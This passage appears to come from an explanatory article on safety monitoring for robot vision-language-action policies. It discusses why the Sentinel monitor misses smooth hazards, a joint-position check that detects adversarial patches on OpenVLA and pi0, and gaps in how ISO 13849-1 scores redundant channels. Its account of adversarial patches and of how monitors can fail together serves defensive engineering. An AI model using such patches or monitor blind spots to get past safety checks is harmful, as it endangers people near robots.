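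Both halves of Sentinel could easily approve the movement onto the hand. The plans agree with one another, so the motion check has nothing to detect. The VLM is asked about the robot's progress, and putting the pan on the counter is progress. A better question wouldn't remove the delay. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second could travel 3.5 metres in that time. Newer models can be faster, but Sentinel was also designed on the assumption that only erratic failures are urgent, and a smooth, consistent movement that burns someone is urgent too. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories may not cover every failure.

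### Comparing the image with the arm's joints

A robot's arm is the one object in view whose position the robot can measure without a camera. Sensors measure the joint angles, and software can use them to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) compares that position with the position inferred from the policy's visual vectors. A large difference suggests that something has disrupted the policy's vision.

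They designed the check to detect adversarial patches. In simulation, its AUROC averaged over four groups of tasks was between 0.974 and 0.999 for OpenVLA and between 0.950 and 0.998 for $\pi_0$, depending on the attack. Its advantage over image-only checks was clearest when a second, natural-looking robot arm appeared in the picture. The best of five image-only checks detected the extra arm in OpenVLA's input with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.974 for the joint-position check. Under changed lighting and backgrounds, the joint-position check's AUROC never fell below 0.9.

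When the check detects a patch, the defence makes the policy's encoder ignore the suspicious part of the image. On three groups of tasks, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0–10% to 58–75%, close to its normal 68–78%. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a real arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the check detected the patch in all 20 trials, and the robot completed the task in 16.

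The check needs no new sensor if the robot already measures its joints, but it needs an accurate model of the arm and a calibrated camera. A knocked camera would make the calculated position wrong and could cause false alarms. The check's visual half also depends on the policy's own encoder, so it tests that encoder rather than providing an independent view of the scene.

Joint angles contain no information about anything outside the robot. In the kitchen example, the arm appears exactly where it should, so the check passes even though the hand is missing from the vectors. Even a perfect result can't confirm that the object under the pan is a cloth rather than a hand. Wang and colleagues state a similar limit for attacks that change how the policy perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the arm.

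The repair also has a risk similar to that of image restoration. Ignoring part of the image may help the robot finish its task, but the hand could be in that part. When a robot is near people, stopping in response to the alarm would be safer than continuing with part of the image ignored.

### Separation and diversity in safety standards

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, requires designers of two-channel systems to guard against a single cause that disables both channels. Its 2015 edition scores these precautions on a checklist worth up to 100 points, and a design needs at least 65. Physical separation of the signal paths, such as separate wiring, is worth 15 points, and diversity, which means using different technologies, designs or physical principles, is worth 20. Most of the other points are for protection against electrical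 faults, interference, contamination, heat and vibration.

A design with no diversity can therefore score 80 and pass. Two monitors could run the same encoder on separate, well-shielded computers and meet the threshold, although both would miss the same shaded hand. There is a good case for giving diversity points to a camera paired with a depth sensor, but a weaker one for two cameras with different encoders, because both measure visible light. Like the beta factor, the score doesn't measure which hazards the channels miss together.

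The policy also doesn't count as one of the two channels, because both channels must be able to bring the machine to a safe state, and the policy is what they are meant to stop. A robot with one monitor therefore has one safety channel, even if its policy usually perceives hands well.

Possenti and colleagues explain that road vehicle standards distinguish between hazards from equipment that malfunctions (ISO 26262) and hazards from equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation (ISO 21448). The same distinction would be useful here because an encoder that can't represent a shaded hand has not malfunctioned, so engineers who look only for broken parts would never find that cause.

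Newer documents may address learned models and mobile robots more directly. ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers functional safety and AI, and ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that must actively balance, such as humanoids. In June 2026, NVIDIA called the first an "emerging" standard and said it was contributing to the second, which suggests that both were still in preparation. NVIDIA, which supplies safety systems, also said it convenes the work on TS 22440, so it is helping to write the rules for such systems.

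A balancing robot is harder for the monitor to stop safely. An arm bolted to a counter can usually hold still, but a humanoid that loses power while carrying a hot pan may fall on the person the monitor was meant to protect. It has to stop in a controlled way, such as by lifting the pan clear and stepping back. To do that safely, it has to perceive where it is stepping, possibly with the same encoder that missed the hand.
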